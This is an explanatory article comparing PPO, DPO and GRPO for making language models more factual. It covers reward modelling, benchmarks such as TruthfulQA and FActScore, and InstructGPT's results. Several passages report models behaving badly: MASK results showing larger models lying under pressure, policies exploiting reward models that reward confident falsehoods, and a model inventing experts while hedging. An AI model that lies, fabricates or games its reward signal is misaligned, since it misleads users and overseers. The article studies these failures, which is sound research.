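# PPO and DPO for making language models more factual: how they use feedback, and their strengths and limits

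## What factuality means and how feedback on answers trains a model

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) train a language model on judgements about its answers. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text and answers a question by producing likely text, one piece at a time. Both methods start with a model that can already answer questions and shift its probabilities towards the kind of answer that a judge preferred. OpenAI used PPO in 2022 to build InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that follows instructions. DPO appeared in May 2023 and spread quickly, largely because it is simpler to run. Neither method is specific to facts, but researchers have used both to make models' answers more accurate, with mixed results. Interpreting those results requires being clear about what counts as a factual answer.

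### Factual, truthful, calibrated, helpful

Factuality is how well the claims in an answer agree with the facts, as checked against evidence. A hallucination is a false or unsupported claim that a model states as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave dates in July, June and January, all of them wrong because the birthday is in autumn.

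Papers define hallucination differently. *HalluScore* (2026), a test of question answering, counts a wrong answer that expresses doubt as an error but not a hallucination, which fits the definition above. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) counts only text that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the prompt. An example from that paper shows how factuality and truthfulness can differ, if we take a truthful model to be one that asserts only what it has grounds to believe. A model whose training data ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. By the end of 2024 that was false, because Paris had held the Games, yet the answer agreed with all the information the model had. An answer can also be factual without being truthful. If one of the three birthday guesses had been correct, the model would still have had no grounds to believe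 it.

*Truthful AI* (2021), an early proposal for standards of AI speech, allows for the Tokyo case by targeting "negligent falsehoods", statements that a system of its time should have been able to recognise as too likely to be false. It also separates truthfulness from honesty, which requires only that a statement match the system's own belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured this difference by asking models about the same matter twice, once neutrally and once under pressure to lie, and treating the neutral answer as the belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). A gain in factuality is therefore poor evidence of a gain in honesty.

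A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. A model that answers a hundred questions with 70% confidence and gets thirty of them wrong is perfectly calibrated, even though it is often wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining, the first stage of training, pushes a model towards calibration, and that later stages may make it less calibrated.

Helpfulness is also different from factuality. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) asked GPT-3 models of several sizes what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest model replied that you smash a mirror, which is true but doesn't help the person asking. The largest gave a more responsive but false answer, that you get seven years of bad luck.

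### From raw text to preference pairs

Training runs in stages, each building on the model the previous one produced. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge and many of its errors. Some errors come from falsehoods in the text, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a model would make errors even if the text were flawless, because some facts follow no pattern and appear too rarely to learn. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

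The next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write example answers and the model learns to imitate them. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 prompts at this stage. Imitation is limited because the model sees good answers but never learns which of its own answers are bad.

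Preference pairs supply that missing information. Each has two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the preferred one. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Every two answers in a ranking form a pair, so four ranked answers make six pairs.

A label of this kind says only "better" or "worse", whereas an optimiser wants a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a judge preferring the first answer depends only on the gap between the two scores:

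p(first preferred) = sigmoid(r1 − r2), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the first answer scores 2 and the second scores 1. The gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that judges will choose the first answer 73% of the time. A gap of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score.

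A reward model learns these scores from preference pairs and can then give any answer a single score, including answers that no judge has seen. The training penalty for each pair is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the judge's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the judge chose the first answer and 1.31 if the judge chose the second. In the second case, training moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

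The last stage optimises the model on these preferences. PPO samples new answers and scores them with the reward model. DPO trains directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, although Lambert points out in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that it still learns a reward implicitly.

The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for truth. Its scores are chosen to best fit the judges' labels, so a confident falsehood that fools the judges scores well. A short biography by ChatGPT in 2023 contained about 35 separate claims, and a label comparing two such biographies shows which one the judge preferred but not which claims decided it.

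Much therefore depends on who or what judges the answers. Feedback may come from people, from another language model acting as judge, or from an automatic fact-checker that looks claims up. Much factuality work relies on the last two because human checking is expensive. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) report in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* that professional fact-checkers needed about 9 minutes per model-written biography, and that checking 505 of them cost about $2,000. That is roughly 76 hours of work for a dataset that would be small for preference training. Tian and colleagues therefore used no human labels, taking some preferences from an automatic checker that consulted Wikipedia and others from the model's own confidence in its claims.

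### Measuring factuality

The most common test for short answers has been TruthfulQA. Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions on which some people hold a false belief, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. They tested their first questions on the largest GPT-3 and discarded any it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used that experience to write the other 380. An answer counts as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model could score 100% by always answering "No comment". Lin and colleagues therefore scored informativeness separately. A human participant with internet access gave truthful answers 94% of the time, and answers that were both truthful and informative 87% of the time. The best model of 2021 scored 58% and 21%.

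TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice form, but a model can score well on it without seeing the questions. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% with the questions hidden. The benchmark's creators responded with a version that pairs one correct answer with one incorrect answer, but this version can still be partly solved without the questions. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that told correct from incorrect answers with 68.9% accuracy using only six surface features, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. The classifier relied mostly on negation, which Namjoo and colleagues concede is partly natural, since the right response to a misconception is often a denial. Still, a training method could raise a model's multiple-choice score merely by making it more likely to deny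 and hedge. Namjoo and colleagues have released a cleaned set of 476 pairs on which the surface features are nearly useless. Bang and colleagues add that some of the official answers are wrong and that the questions have ended up in training data, so high scores by recent models are hard to interpret.

Long answers need a different approach, because a biography is seldom simply true or false. FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced, splits an answer into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and checks each one against a source such as Wikipedia. The score is factual precision, the share of claims that the source supports:

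factual precision = supported claims / all claims

Human checkers gave ChatGPT's biographies a score of 58.3%. Min and colleagues then automated the procedure, since checking 6,500 answers from a range of models by hand would have cost $26,000. One version of the automatic checker gave ChatGPT a score within half a point of the human figure. Its verdicts on individual claims were much less reliable, with an F1 score of 70.5 out of 100. F1 falls both when a checker misses unsupported claims and when it flags supported ones. The overall score was still accurate because these two kinds of mistake largely cancelled out. Such mistakes are tolerable when comparing models, but they are a bigger problem in training, where a single one can cause the wrong answer in a preference pair to be marked as the better one.

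*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extends the idea beyond biographies. It extracts only claims that are verifiable in principle, leaving out advice, opinion and metaphor, and checks them against Google Search results. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses it as its main measure, with GPT-5 doing the checking. When people checked 320 claims against the search results, they found that the results supported 55%, contradicted under 3%, and were inconclusive for nearly all the rest. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as "unsupported", so a low score may reflect obscure or vague claims as well as false ones.

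A more basic defect of precision is that it ignores how many true claims an answer contains. Suppose answer A makes 10 claims, all of them true, and answer B makes 30, of which 28 are true. A has the higher precision, at 100% against 93.3%, although B gives the reader 18 more true claims along with two false ones. Which answer is better depends on the subject, since two errors about drug doses are worse than two about film credits, but precision doesn't account for this tradeoff. Real models also differ in this way. Min and colleagues found that GPT-4 and ChatGPT had comparable precision, but GPT-4's biographies contained 61 claims on average and ChatGPT's 37.

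One remedy is to report the detail level next to precision. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, define it as the number of correct facts in an answer. They avoid using length for this purpose because a model can lengthen an answer with inventions. VeriScore instead folds detail into the score. It sets a target number of claims, K, for each kind of question, usually the median across the models under test, and computes recall as the number of supported claims divided by K, with a ceiling of 1. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, which is 2PR / (P + R). The choice of K matters a great deal, as the two answers show:

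| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10 | 30 |
| Supported claims (detail level) | 10 | 28 |
| Factual precision | 100% | 93.3% |
| VeriScore if K = 10 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| VeriScore if K = 30 | 0.50 | 0.93 |

The short answer still scores slightly higher with a target of 10, but much lower with a target of 30. Since the target, K, usually depends on which models are compared, VeriScore figures from different papers may not be comparable.

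None of these measures shows whether an answer was useful to the person who asked. For that, researchers commonly report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. A rate of 50% means the judge has no overall preference. Ouyang and colleagues' human judges preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. In more recent work the judge is usually another language model, which is cheap and quick. But a win rate from such a judge is weak evidence of factual accuracy, because even the best models struggle to assess the accuracy of a long answer, as Chen and colleagues observe.

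## How PPO and DPO each learn from a comparison

Although PPO learns from answers generated during training and DPO, in its original form, from a fixed set of pairs, both optimize the same objective and in theory reach the same solution.

### The objective they share

Researchers call the language model in training the policy, since it is a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. A frozen copy of the starting model, usually as it stood after SFT, is the reference model. Both methods look for the policy that maximises

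expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

The expected reward is the average score of the policy's answers. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(policy probability / reference probability) over the answers the policy gives. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they move apart. Multiplying the divergence by a number β gives the KL penalty, so a larger β penalizes the same divergence more. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain that the penalty keeps the policy near answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

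This problem has an exact solution:

new probability = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerator over every possible answer, so that the probabilities add up to 1. If we call this solution π*, we can rewrite the objective as β log Z − β × KL(policy, π*). The policy doesn't affect Z, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is the one with zero divergence, which is π*.

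Suppose we ask for the capital of Australia, and the reference model answers "Canberra" with probability 0.6, "Sydney" with probability 0.3 and "I don't know" with probability 0.1. Let β be 0.5. A confident, elaborate answer about Sydney fools one judge into scoring it above a plain "Canberra". Another judge scores the answers accurately.

| Answer | Reference model | Reward from the misled judge | Result | Reward that tracks truth | Result |
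|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 60% | 0.5 | 41% | 1 | 97% |
| Sydney | 30% | 1 | 56% | −1 | 1% |
| I don't know | 10% | 0 | 3% | 0 | 2% |

With the misled judge, the numerator is 0.3 × exp(1 / 0.5), or about 2.22, for "Sydney", 1.63 for "Canberra" and 0.10 for "I don't know". These add up to 3.95, so the new probability of "Sydney" is 2.22 / 3.95, or 56%. The new policy scores 0.69 on the objective, compared with 0.60 for the unchanged model and 0.40 for always answering "Sydney". The optimisation worked correctly, but the model became less factual. Either method will have this effect if it optimises this feedback faithfully.

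The penalty limits the damage a misled judge can do, but it also limits how much the model learns from a truthful one. With β at 2, the misled judge raises Sydney only to 36%, and the truthful judge raises Canberra only to 78%. With β at 0.1, the misled judge raises Sydney to 99%.

### PPO, step by step

Nobody can apply the formula directly to a real model, because Z is a sum over every text the model could write. One also can't simply differentiate the expected reward, because the model picks its words in discrete draws. PPO avoids both problems by using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things, receives scores and makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it for simulated robots and Atari games. In a language model, each move is to write the next token, which is a word or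 piece of a word.

At the start of each PPO round, the policy samples an answer to each prompt in a batch, and the program records the probability the policy gave each token when sampling it.

The reward model then scores each finished answer. The program also subtracts the KL penalty, β × log(policy probability / reference probability), from the reward at each token. An answer therefore loses reward when it uses wording the reference model would rarely use. Ouyang and colleagues added this penalty to keep the policy from over-optimising the reward model.

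A raw score is little help in deciding whether to encourage an answer, because every answer to an easy prompt may score well. PPO therefore trains a second network, the value model, to predict from the prompt and the answer so far how much reward is still to come. The value model often starts as a copy of the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues started theirs from a 6-billion-parameter reward model, even for a 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because training reward models of the larger size could be unstable.

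The difference between what happened and what the value model expected is the advantage. Schulman and colleagues compute it from the surprise at each token:

surprise at t = reward at t + γ × value at t+1 − value at t

advantage at t = surprise at t + γλ × surprise at t+1 + (γλ)² × surprise at t+2 + …

The constants γ and λ lie between 0 and 1 and discount later surprises. If both are 1, the sum equals the reward still to come minus the value model's prediction.

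Suppose each answer in the Canberra example is a single token and the misled judge scores the answers. The average reward at the start is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.6, which is what a good value model would predict. Sydney then has an advantage of +0.4, Canberra −0.1 and "I don't know" −0.6. Canberra becomes less likely despite its positive reward, because that reward is below average.

Last comes the update. For each token, PPO computes the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled, and maximises

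min( ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage )

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the allowed range with the nearest end of that range. Schulman and colleagues suggest 0.2 for ε. Sydney started at 0.30, so raising its probability beyond 0.36 in this round does not improve the objective further. Canberra started at 0.60, so lowering its probability below 0.48 gives no further gain either. Taking the minimum matters when an update has moved a probability the wrong way. If Sydney had fallen to 0.20, the unclipped term would be the smaller one, and its full gradient would pull the probability back up. A probability can still overshoot these limits, because the clip only removes the incentive to move past them.

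PPO makes several passes over the batch in this way, trains the value model to reduce its squared error, then discards the answers and samples new ones. The clip restrains the change in each round, and the KL penalty restrains the total distance from the reference model. Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was −0.39 with no restraint on the step and 0.82 with clipping at 0.2. Their best alternative to clipping, a penalty on each step's divergence, averaged 0.74.

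The value model is the awkward part. It is usually about as large as the policy, and it has to learn a prediction for every token even though the reward model's score normally arrives only at the last one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without it. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each with the rest:

advantage of answer i = (reward i − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

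Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. Suppose the policy answers the capital question four times: "Canberra", "Canberra", "Sydney" and "I don't know". The misled judge's rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 0. Their average is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.35, so the advantages are 0, 0, +1.41 and −1.41. With truthful rewards, the advantages are +0.90, +0.90, −1.51 and −0.30. If all the answers earn the same score, there is nothing to learn from that prompt. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio but moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO with 64 answers per question raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set.

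### How DPO gets rid of the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues started from the exact solution and read it backwards. The formula gives the best policy for a known reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a known policy would be best:

reward = β × log(policy probability / reference probability) + β × log Z

Z is still out of reach. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards, and two answers to the same prompt share the same Z, so it cancels. The predicted chance that a judge prefers answer w to answer l becomes

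p = sigmoid( β × log(policy(w) / reference(w)) − β × log(policy(l) / reference(l)) )

DPO's loss is −log p, averaged over the preference pairs. This is the same loss that trains a reward model, except that the policy's own log-ratios, each multiplied by β, replace the reward model's scores. These scaled log-ratios are called implicit rewards. Training uses the probabilities of the two existing answers in each pair, so it requires no sampling.

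In one pair, the judge preferred Canberra to Sydney, and β is again 0.5. At the start, the policy and reference are identical, so both implicit rewards are 0, p is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the policy's probability of Canberra to 0.72 and lowers that of Sydney to 0.18, their ratios to the reference probabilities become 1.2 and 0.6. The gap in implicit reward is then 0.35, so p rises to 0.59 and the loss falls to 0.53.

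The gradient shows what drives that movement:

gradient of the loss = −β × sigmoid(implicit reward of l − implicit reward of w) × (gradient of log policy(w) − gradient of log policy(l))

Descending this gradient makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The sigmoid in the middle is a weight, which is 0.5 at the start of the example and 0.41 after the move. It approaches 1 for a pair that the implicit rewards order wrongly, and 0 for a pair they already order correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could cause the model to degenerate. The weight depends only on how wrong the model is about the pair. Lambert points out in his online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the label doesn't record how strong the preference is, so a pair separated by a dangerous falsehood counts as much as one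 separated by a clumsy phrase.

DPO also reaches the exact solution only if the labels are as noisy as the Bradley-Terry model implies. In the truthful case, the rewards for Canberra and Sydney differ by 2, so the model predicts that judges will prefer Canberra with probability sigmoid(2), or 88% of the time. If they do, the loss is lowest at exactly that gap. If they prefer Canberra every time, as one expects when the feedback is a fact-check, the loss keeps falling as Sydney's share shrinks towards zero, and β no longer determines where the policy ends up.

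### Why two methods with one solution give different models

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), defined as fitting a reward model and then optimising against it, typically with PPO. Both methods reach the same optimum if preference data is unlimited, the reward model can express the true reward and the policy can express the best answers. Actual training doesn't fully meet any of these conditions.

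DPO's loss depends only on how the two answers in a pair have moved relative to each other. In the example, the loss was 0.53 with Canberra at 0.72 and Sydney at 0.18. It would also be 0.53 with Canberra at 0.24 and Sydney at 0.06, because the ratios, 0.4 and 0.2, still differ by a factor of two. The remaining 70% of the probability can then go to any other answer. In the example the only other answer is "I don't know", but a real model might just as well say "Melbourne".

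*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proves that every policy PPO can reach from a set of preferences also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO can't reach every policy that minimises the DPO loss. Its counterexample has three answers. The reference model gives the third a probability of zero, and the data contain one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. Any policy that never gives the second answer minimises the DPO loss, including one that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90%. PPO can't produce that policy because it multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by an exponential, which leaves the third answer's probability at zero.

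The theorem shows that the loss permits bad solutions, but training might still avoid them. To check, Xu and colleagues built a toy problem with eight prompts and eight possible answers, and preference data covering only some of the prompt-answer pairs. DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model trained for PPO also overrated some unseen answers, but PPO still learned the best policy. PPO generates such answers during training, so the KL penalty applies to them.

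Real language models behave the same way, sometimes drastically. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train models on a single prompt with one-word answers. Teaching the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. Llama-3-8B, taught to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", became more likely to say "Maybe", "No" or "Never". In a more realistic test, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs in which the preferred answer refused an unsafe request lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

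Razin and colleagues traced the effect to pairs whose answers have similar internal representations in the model. The push towards one answer and the push away from the other then largely cancel, and the remaining update can make a third answer more likely. Dropping the most similar pairs prevented the drop in refusals, and worked better than the common remedy of adding an SFT term to the loss. Their experiments did not concern factual accuracy, but the finding is worrying for it because natural pairs for teaching facts, such as two biographies that differ in one date, can be nearly identical.

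An online method exposes such drift sooner. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared offline DPO with GRPO on a task that requires answers in a strict format. With a low β, the model trained with DPO tended to lose the format, since nothing in the preference pairs constrained the other answers it might give. GRPO sampled answers from the model during training, and each malformed one received a reward of −1.

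That protection depends on accurate scores. PPO's reward model is trained on answers from an earlier model, and PPO moves the policy towards whatever the reward model rates highly, including answers it rates highly by mistake. The problem is worst on topics that the reward model's training data covers poorly. The KL penalty is one defence, and it can be smaller when the reward model is better. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used a penalty coefficient (β) of 0.05 in general and 0.0325 with larger reward models of 70 billion parameters. Another defence is to retrain the reward model on the policy's latest answers during training, which *DeepSeekMath* also tried.

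DPO can also run online, sampling fresh pairs from the current policy and having a judge or reward model label them. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) proves that the difference between this version's objective and the RLHF objective vanishes as the sampled answers come to cover everything the policy might say, though no finite run gets that far. Fresh answers may not fully explain the gains, however. In controlled experiments, Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, found that a key reason repeated rounds of DPO beat a single offline run is the separate preference model that labels the new pairs. Using such a model also brings back PPO's weakness, which is that the policy can exploit the model's biases. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, offline DPO improved on the baseline by about 0.6 and held the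 gain, while online DPO with the same reward model stayed within 0.2 of the baseline. *CroCo* attributes the failure to this exploitation.

### Which method wins, and when

DPO did better than PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' first comparisons, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summary above a human-written one about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. Within a year, Xu and colleagues reported that PPO did better, in tests that used harder tasks and a more carefully tuned PPO. They also tested iterative DPO, which samples answers from the latest model, labels them and trains again.

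| Test | SFT model | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers (Llama 2, 7B) | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness relative to a published model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory programming problems solved (Code Llama, 34B) | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, competition problems solved (Code Llama, 34B) | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

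When the starting model had never seen answers like those in the preference data, 55.4% of its answers were safe after DPO, compared with 99.5% after PPO. SFT on safe answers from the preference data raised DPO's figure to 71.8%, and also removing pairs whose two answers had the same safety label raised it to 95.8%. The difference between the methods was smaller on general dialogue, where GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, and the rest were ties.

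The programming results are the most telling because the feedback came from running the code against test cases, which made it nearly perfect. Yet DPO produced meaningless fragments on CodeContests, so good feedback doesn't guarantee a good result, at least when the pairs come from a fixed dataset. But much of PPO's lead came from tuning. Basic PPO with small batches solved 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, less than half the SFT model's score and well below iterative DPO. Normalising the advantages raised this to 38.1%, larger batches then raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model towards the policy raised it to 44.4%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, even the tuned version did slightly worse than SFT. None of these tests measured factuality.

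Shi and colleagues offer an explanation for the conflicting results. If the reward model can express the true reward but the policy is too limited to express the best answers, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better, because it finds the best policy within reach. Online sampling does not always let DPO catch up. If only the reward model is limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF, because it learns from the data without going through the faulty reward model. If both are limited, either method can do better. Shi and colleagues use this to explain the earlier experiments, in which Rafailov and colleagues' PPO used a small, briefly trained reward model and Xu and colleagues' PPO used test cases as the reward. They proposed that explanation after the results were known, but they also tested their account directly on GPT-2-Large, a model with 774 million parameters. RLHF did better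 when they froze half of the policy's layers, and DPO did better when they froze most of the reward model's layers.

Shi and colleagues add a second reason, which concerns limited data. A reward model only has to score a finished answer, while DPO's policy has to spread the same judgement over individual tokens, and the right probability for an early token depends on how the reference model is likely to continue the answer. That is more complicated to learn, even when the reward is simple. They constructed a two-token task with n preference pairs, in which an answer has d features and only k of them affect the judge. The reward model's error shrinks like k log(d) / n, but DPO's shrinks no faster than d / n. With 1,000 features of which 50 matter, these rates are 345 / n and 1,000 / n, ignoring constants. The proof relies on an estimator designed to exploit the small number of relevant features,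 and a version that is practical to compute has a weaker guarantee. Still, when they trained GPT-2-Large on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs, the ordinary reward model made better use of scarce data than DPO's implicit reward.

### What each method costs

| | PPO | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in use | policy, value, reward, reference | policy, reward, reference | policy, reference |
| Models it trains | policy and value | policy | policy |
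| New answers during training | yes | yes, several per prompt | none |
| Feedback it needs | a score for any answer | a score for any answer | labelled pairs |

These are the standard forms of PPO and DPO. PPO and GRPO can use an automatic fact-checker instead of a reward model. Online DPO, like PPO and GRPO, has to generate and label answers during training.

Memory use depends largely on the number of models loaded. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) measured 41.4 GB per GPU for standard PPO and 27.5 GB for a variant that loads three models and trains only one. DPO can use even less, because its reference model never changes and its answers are known in advance. One can therefore compute all the reference probabilities beforehand and unload the reference model, which Lambert says halves the peak memory.

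Computing time depends more on whether the model has to write new answers during training. A model can process an existing 500-token answer in one pass, but needs 500 sequential steps to write one. PPO and GRPO both require this writing. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that DPO's computing requirements are close to those of SFT. Removing the value model, as GRPO does, saves relatively little time. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026), a batch took 14.1 minutes with PPO and 12.9 with GRPO. For DPO, someone has to produce and label the answer pairs first, but can then reuse them for any number of training runs.

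DPO's reputation for needing little tuning has not held up as well. Rafailov and colleagues reported good results with virtually no tuning. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with many combinations of β and learning rate (the size of each training step). For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best combination would beat the worst in about 84% of comparisons, and the worst left the model below its SFT starting point. Good settings did not carry over reliably to another model size or dataset. Loss on held-out pairs, the obvious measure for choosing settings, was a poor guide. For the smallest model, the setting with the lowest loss did worst in chat.

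The best learning rate for DPO also depends on the test. Mahadik and colleagues evaluated each model on chat quality, as judged by another language model, and on a set of fixed benchmarks, including TruthfulQA. At 4 billion parameters, the best learning rate for the fixed benchmarks was five times the best one for chat. Results on the fixed benchmarks also hardly agreed with one another. Someone who tunes DPO for chat quality may therefore miss a more accurate model that they could have trained on the same data.

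PPO's extra components let it score each new answer during training, which DPO does not do. PPO can therefore use prompts for which nobody has collected preferences, and it can penalise an error that first appears halfway through training. DPO's implicit reward can also score any answer, but offline training never applies it to a new one. If the policy starts inventing a kind of falsehood that appears in none of the pairs, the DPO loss will not reflect it.

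## What general human preferences did to truthfulness under PPO and DPO

Three experiments from 2022 to 2024 measured truthfulness after PPO or DPO training on general preferences, which were collected without systematically checking answers against evidence. The experiments are now of historical interest because their models were far weaker than today's. Their results seem at first to disagree, since truthfulness rose in one experiment, fell in another, and depended on the dataset and algorithm in the third.

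### What InstructGPT's labellers rewarded

Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when ranking answers for training, and the reward model learned from those rankings. For the final evaluations, they told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Using that order in training would have meant deciding when the model should refuse a request, which the researchers left for later work.

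The instructions for the final evaluations were quite specific about truth. For example, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful answer rejects the premise and doesn't just call the matter unclear. But an evaluator could still choose the less truthful of two answers if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and not about a subject like medicine or law.

In the main results, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3. On "closed-domain" tasks, such as summarising a text, where the answer should contain only information from the text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But GPT-3 had been through neither SFT nor PPO, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of PPO from that of SFT.

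An appendix to the paper gives TruthfulQA results for each stage, as scored by automatic judges. These are the figures for the largest models, with 175 billion parameters:

| Model | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% |
| SFT | 51.5% | 27.1% |
| PPO | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| PPO with pretraining text mixed in (InstructGPT) | 71.2% | 68.9% |

Most of the improvement on this test came from PPO. SFT nearly doubled the share of truthful answers, but almost half of those answers told the user nothing. The PPO model was truthful 24 points more often than the SFT model and almost never gave an uninformative answer. About half of its 48-point lead in the last column therefore came from avoiding falsehoods and half from answering the question.

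However, the gain depended on the prompt. When Ouyang and colleagues added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, the plain PPO model was truthful 94.4% of the time, but only 58.8% of its answers were both truthful and informative. InstructGPT did worse on both measures, at 61.0% and 31.5%.

Unlike the plain PPO model, InstructGPT was also trained on ordinary pretraining text during PPO, which Ouyang and colleagues added to limit performance losses on other benchmarks. In the table, this lowered the share of truthful and informative answers by about six points. At 1.3 billion parameters, the drop was 24 points, and the resulting model was slightly less truthful than GPT-3 of the same size. One possible reason is that the model learned the falsehoods TruthfulQA tests for from pretraining text.

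On closed-domain tasks, however, InstructGPT made things up more than twice as often as the SFT models, though less often than GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced the models, reports rates of invented material of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for the SFT models and 17.2% for InstructGPT. The paper's figure for InstructGPT is somewhat higher, at 21%, but both comparisons hold with either figure.

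This comparison doesn't establish that PPO undid part of what SFT had achieved, because PPO didn't start from these SFT models. Ouyang and colleagues trained these models for 16 passes over the example answers, but started PPO from models trained for only two passes, with some pretraining text mixed in. Those starting models may have made things up more than 7.8% of the time, in which case PPO did less harm than it appears to have done, or none.

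The same training looked good on one test and poor on the other, possibly because labellers can spot some errors more easily than others, though nobody tested this explanation. TruthfulQA includes a question about whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and a labeller who knows the answer can quickly spot a false reply. To catch an invented detail in a summary, the labeller has to compare it with the source line by line. Longer answers, which judges often like, can also contain more invented details.

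Labellers could also reward the appearance of caution. Ouyang and colleagues had told them to value epistemic humility, and suspected that this taught the model to hedge too much. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that there was no clear answer, that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain out of its altered state, and that no hard scientific evidence supports these theories. The experts don't exist, so the example shows that a model can hedge and fabricate in the same reply. It doesn't show how common such answers were, because Ouyang and colleagues picked the prompt to illustrate a failure.

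### How much of the loss came from SFT

InstructGPT predates DPO, but *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) tested both algorithms, starting each from the same SFT model. It used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which crowdworkers chose the better of two replies in a conversation. The models were Llama-7B and the 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameter versions of Pythia, a family of open models built for research. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average, but most of the fall happened during SFT, before PPO or DPO began.

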